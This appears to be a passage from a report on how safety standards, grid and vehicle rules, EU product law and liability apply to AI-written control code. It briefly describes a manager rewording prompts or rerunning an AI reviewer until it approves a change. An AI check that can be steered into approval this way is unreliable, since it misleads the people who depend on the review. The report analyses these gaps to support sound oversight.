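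ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has developers assign a tool confidence level (TCL) to the software tools they use. They first ask whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the vehicle's software or leave one undetected. If so, they judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the error. With high confidence, the tool is rated TCL1 and needs no qualification, while with low confidence it is rated TCL3 and needs the most. A model that writes brake software could be rated TCL1 at a company with thorough checks and TCL3 at one without them.

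Aviation has the clearest rules on when developers must qualify a tool and when they can check its output instead. DO-330 explains how to qualify tools for aircraft software developed under DO-178C. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output in the usual way. A code generator for the most critical software needs the top level, TQL-1, if its output isn't verified. Meeting that level is about as demanding as developing the flight software itself. If developers carry out every normal check on the generated code, the generator doesn't need qualification.

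### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Nobody can show that a tool meets its specification if the specification doesn't determine the output. A tester can check CERN's generator against its fixed translation rules, but no model developer documents which program its model will write when asked to "stop the tank from overflowing".

Each new version of a tool also needs qualification. Under IEC 61508, engineers may reuse evidence from the previous version if they can show that the new one is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. A compiler maker can list what it changed, but a company that retrains a model can't list every program the model will now write differently. If the model runs on the company's servers, the site may not control when the new version arrives. A change to the instructions or documents that accompany each request can matter as much as a new model.

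Varying output also weakens validation tests. Even if a model answers 1,000 representative requests correctly, the formula used earlier for failure-free runs gives an error rate that could be as high as 0.3% (3/1,000) at 95% confidence. A site that makes 2,000 edits a year could then expect up to six faulty ones. Current models are far from passing such a test. In CycleBench, about 12% of GPT-5.5's directly generated programs compiled but misbehaved, which would mean about 120 failures in 1,000 requests.

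A site can run a fixed version of an AI model on its own computers and turn off the randomness in the model's output. The same request then normally produces the same program, which makes faults easier to investigate. But another engineer may word the request differently, and the model may then produce an incorrect program even if the first one was correct.

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. It advises against using AI to correct faults during operation at SIL 2 and above, but it has no rule for AI that writes code. EL-Sayed describes a draft third edition, as it stood in November 2024, that would relate qualification to checking more precisely. For tools that generate or transform code, the draft sets these minimum qualification levels:

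| Safety impact of the tool | Users detect errors in its direct output | Users detect errors in data derived from its output | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the most critical case, checking the generated program reduces the requirement from level 4 to level 1. At level 1, the draft highly recommends only a plan for using the tool and user documentation. At level 4, it also highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture, module design and test coverage. An AI model's maker could hardly supply this evidence, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, not from modules designed to a specification.

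ISO and IEC have also been preparing TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI. It builds on their technical report TR 5469 (2024), which classifies uses of AI, including those where AI is used only during development, but sets no requirements. Companies planning a certified project should agree with their assessor at the start on which editions of the standards apply.

### What full checking costs

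If engineers treat the model as an untrusted author, they keep every review and test that a handwritten program would need. Suppose a change to a safety function takes 40 hours: 4 for writing the code and 36 for requirements, review, testing and records. An AI system that wrote the code instantly would save 4 hours, or 10%.

Automated checks can reduce that work. Germinario and colleagues decided that certifying CERN's code generator would take too much time and money. Instead, they check its output, using formal properties and tests derived from the same cause-and-effect table as the program. A language model could replace the generator, because the checks don't depend on how the program was produced.

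Someone still has to write the table correctly. This kind of table suits logic whose outputs depend only on current inputs, such as the tank's overflow trip, which acts whenever the level is too high. It suits the ordinary valve program less well, because that program also depends on the previous command.

Engineers can also put AI-written code through conventional tools that come with qualification evidence. MathWorks' *IEC Certification Kit Supported Standards and Products* lists tools for generating, testing and analysing code, with certificates from the testing body TÜV SÜD. The company warns that using such tools "does not ensure the safety of the software".

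### Could an AI reviewer count as independent?

Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 defines an assessor's independence in terms of people and organisations. For its most demanding assessments, the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. These rules guard against pressure on the assessor as well as shared mistakes, since an engineer may hesitate to reject work that their own manager needs urgently.

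Career concerns don't influence an AI reviewer, but the project team may control its instructions. A manager under pressure could reword the prompt or rerun the review until the reviewer approves the change. Buying the reviewer from another company doesn't prevent this, and models from different companies share many errors.

DO-178C is more permissive about AI review. It treats verification as independent when someone other than the developer does it, and a tool may do the equivalent of the human work. An AI system could in principle be the independent reviewer, but if its output replaces a human check, it must be qualified as a verification tool. This is less demanding than qualifying a code generator, but developers still have to state what the reviewer will detect and show that it does so, and a claim that it "finds most timing errors" would be hard to accept.

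For now, the defensible arrangement is for an AI reviewer to support a human assessor who meets the standard's independence requirements. The assessor should control the AI reviewer's instructions and see the results of every run, including runs in which it raised objections. If the AI reviewer repairs the code it reviews, it becomes a T3 tool, and someone else must check the repair.

### The joint guidance from nine agencies

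In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD in Australia, published guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It warns that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology environments, because such AI can be unreliable and invent information.

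The guidance mainly concerns AI that runs alongside the plant. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures, and the agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business networks. They do not explain whether writing safety code counts as making a safety decision. An agent makes a safety decision if it chooses to raise the tank's trip level from 193.8 to 196 cm, even though ordinary code will carry out that decision. If an engineer calculates the level and the agent only enters it, the engineer has made the decision.

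The agencies come closer to addressing AI-written control software when they discuss AI that actively updates control logic. They advise operators to use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to create points at which a person can intervene. More generally, they want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before anyone notices them.

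The agencies also prefer that a site send data out of the OT network rather than give an AI system lasting access to it. This suits a coding agent because the site can export a copy of the project, let the agent edit it elsewhere, and bring the result back through the approval gate. The agent then never needs a connection to a live controller.

The agencies also advise that logs identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines. They say contracts should require vendors to tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice, and should let operators control whether AI features are on. All of this is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT.

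### Electricity grids

North American utilities face binding rules on configuration changes. CIP-010-4, the current standard from the grid reliability body NERC, requires them to record the firmware and software on their more important systems, including custom software, and to authorise changes to it. In March 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a successor to the standard in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

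NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires utilities to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cybersecurity controls, then verify that those controls still work. For the highest-impact systems, they must test the change before making it, usually in an environment close to the real one, and record how the test environment differs from the real one. They must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. An AI agent that edits software daily could make 35 changes between checks.

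The revised NERC standard's examples of acceptable evidence include change records "authorizing systems to automate changes". NERC wrote the revision largely for virtual machines, which software creates and moves automatically, but the wording doesn't exclude AI agents. A utility could apparently authorise an agent once and then show automated verification of each change, with no requirement that a person read the code.

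NERC's cybersecurity standard does not require proof that a relay trips in time. A software change could add a two-second delay to protection logic without changing any password or network rule. A separate NERC standard, PRC-027, addresses the physical hazard more directly by requiring utilities to have a process for developing and reviewing the settings of certain protection systems.

The new standard also exempts systems that can't perform some of the required actions, such as "black box" firmware devices with few settings. Many relays and controllers might qualify. A utility that uses the exemption must document the limitation and find an equally effective alternative. FERC feared that utilities would use the exemption without oversight, so it ordered NERC to develop criteria and mandatory reporting for it.

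Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the effective date of the new standards. However, the formula it cites, the first quarter to start at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, would make the date 1 July 2028. Utilities may adopt the standards as early as six months after that May date. FERC (2025) has ordered new or modified supply-chain standards within 18 months, which could change the rules on configuration again.

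CIP-010 doesn't cover utilities whose systems all have a low impact rating. It also doesn't apply to households with solar panels, so all 600,000 home inverters in the earlier example could receive faulty firmware without a breach of the standard.

### Vehicles

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. Regulation 156 covers software updates. In the European Union, both have applied to all new vehicles within their scope since July 2024.

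Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer must be able to identify each software version, work out whether an update affects approved systems and find its effects on other parts of the vehicle. If a remote update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These requirements are the same for handwritten and AI-written code.

The duty to trace effects on other systems is meant to catch faults like the one in the Jeep hybrids, where an update to the telematics unit could cut drive power. The duty would not have applied to those American cars, because the United States does not use the UN approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can require a recall for a safety defect. Even under Regulation 156, an inspector mainly examines the manufacturer's process and would not normally read each line of an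 update.

### European product law

Several European laws take effect over the next two years.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited weaknesses and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive: products placed on the market after this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
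| AI Act: high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products under listed safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026. The duties for critical infrastructure had been due on 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't count.

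A coding assistant sold to save engineers time will usually fall outside the high-risk category, even if a customer uses it to write the code for an overflow trip. But a customer that changes the assistant's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties.

The finished program is probably not an AI system either, because inference is central to the Act's definition and a controller that compares a water level with 190 cm doesn't infer anything. The Act's introduction excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, and rules written by a language model don't strictly fit that exclusion. Still, it would be strange for the law to set different requirements for two identical programs because a person wrote one and a language model wrote the other.

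The Machinery Regulation matters more for factory code. It covers complete machines and safety software sold separately. Manufacturers must protect control systems against corruption and keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Anyone who makes a substantial modification, including a digital one, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine or part. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it and it creates a hazard, or raises a risk, that calls for new protective measures. For example, a factory could legally become the manufacturer of a robot arm if its AI agent makes the arm move faster.

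The July amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's direct technical requirements, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek, notes that the rest of that regulation still applies from January 2027.

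The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks, including many controllers and inverters, but not to vehicles covered by EU type approval. Manufacturers must handle security vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and take due care when using third-party components. They must release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. The Act does not require proof that the control logic meets the plant's needs.

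### Buildings

Building rules concentrate on a few dangerous systems. When a site's own fire alarm software is changed, the US fire alarm code NFPA 72 requires technicians to test every function known to be affected. They must also test 10% of the detectors and other initiating devices that the change should not affect, up to 50 devices. This second test can reveal side effects that the programmer missed, so it is a good model for testing AI edits to other control software.

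Lifts have their own safety code, ASME A17.1. IEC 60730 covers software in automatic controls, such as burner controls, and sets stricter requirements where a failure could cause an explosion. Mechanical codes require many larger ventilation systems to shut down when smoke is detected.

Far fewer requirements apply to ordinary heating and ventilation programs. Energy codes may require a schedule, a gap between the temperatures at which heating and cooling start, or automatic control of outdoor air. An inspector might check these functions when the building opens. The codes generally don't require independent review when an AI agent rewrites the program years later, even if the new version turns on the heating in a thousand buildings at once. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will improve the security of new controllers, but owners will still be mostly responsible for faults in their own temperature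 logic.

### Who answers for a faulty change?

The operator is usually the first to be held responsible for a plant's safety. Workplace safety law places duties on the employer, who still has them after handing a task to an AI agent. If the operator gave the agent access to the trip settings, investigators will ask why. A tool vendor would probably argue, as Amazon did about Kiro, that the customer's permissions were at fault.

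An integrator, the contractor that designs and installs a control system, is contractually responsible for its work and may also be liable for negligence. EL-Sayed notes that developers are responsible for qualifying the tools they use. An integrator that delivers unchecked code can't easily defend itself by saying that an AI model wrote the code.

When firmware causes harm, the device manufacturer is the clearest party to sue. Europe's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, and an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. If faulty inverter firmware starts a house fire, the family's claim is the same whether an employee or an AI model wrote the code.

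The directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. An operator whose agent writes the tank program might therefore face the same liability to an injured neighbour. The operator could not claim under the directive for its own spilled petrol or damaged pumps, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used solely for business. Whether the operator recovers those losses depends on its contracts and insurance.

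Tool vendors and model makers are harder to hold liable. Their software is also a product, but an assistant that wrote a program is not obviously a component of the controller that later runs it. Vendors also tell engineers to review the output, so they can argue that the customer's approval caused the harm rather than the AI's draft. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so courts must settle these arguments under the new directive, national law and the parties' contracts.

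The outcome of many of these cases may depend on records. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company does not. A manufacturer that has paid a victim and wants to recover the money from its tool vendor will probably need to show which model version wrote the code, what the engineer asked for and which checks the program passed.
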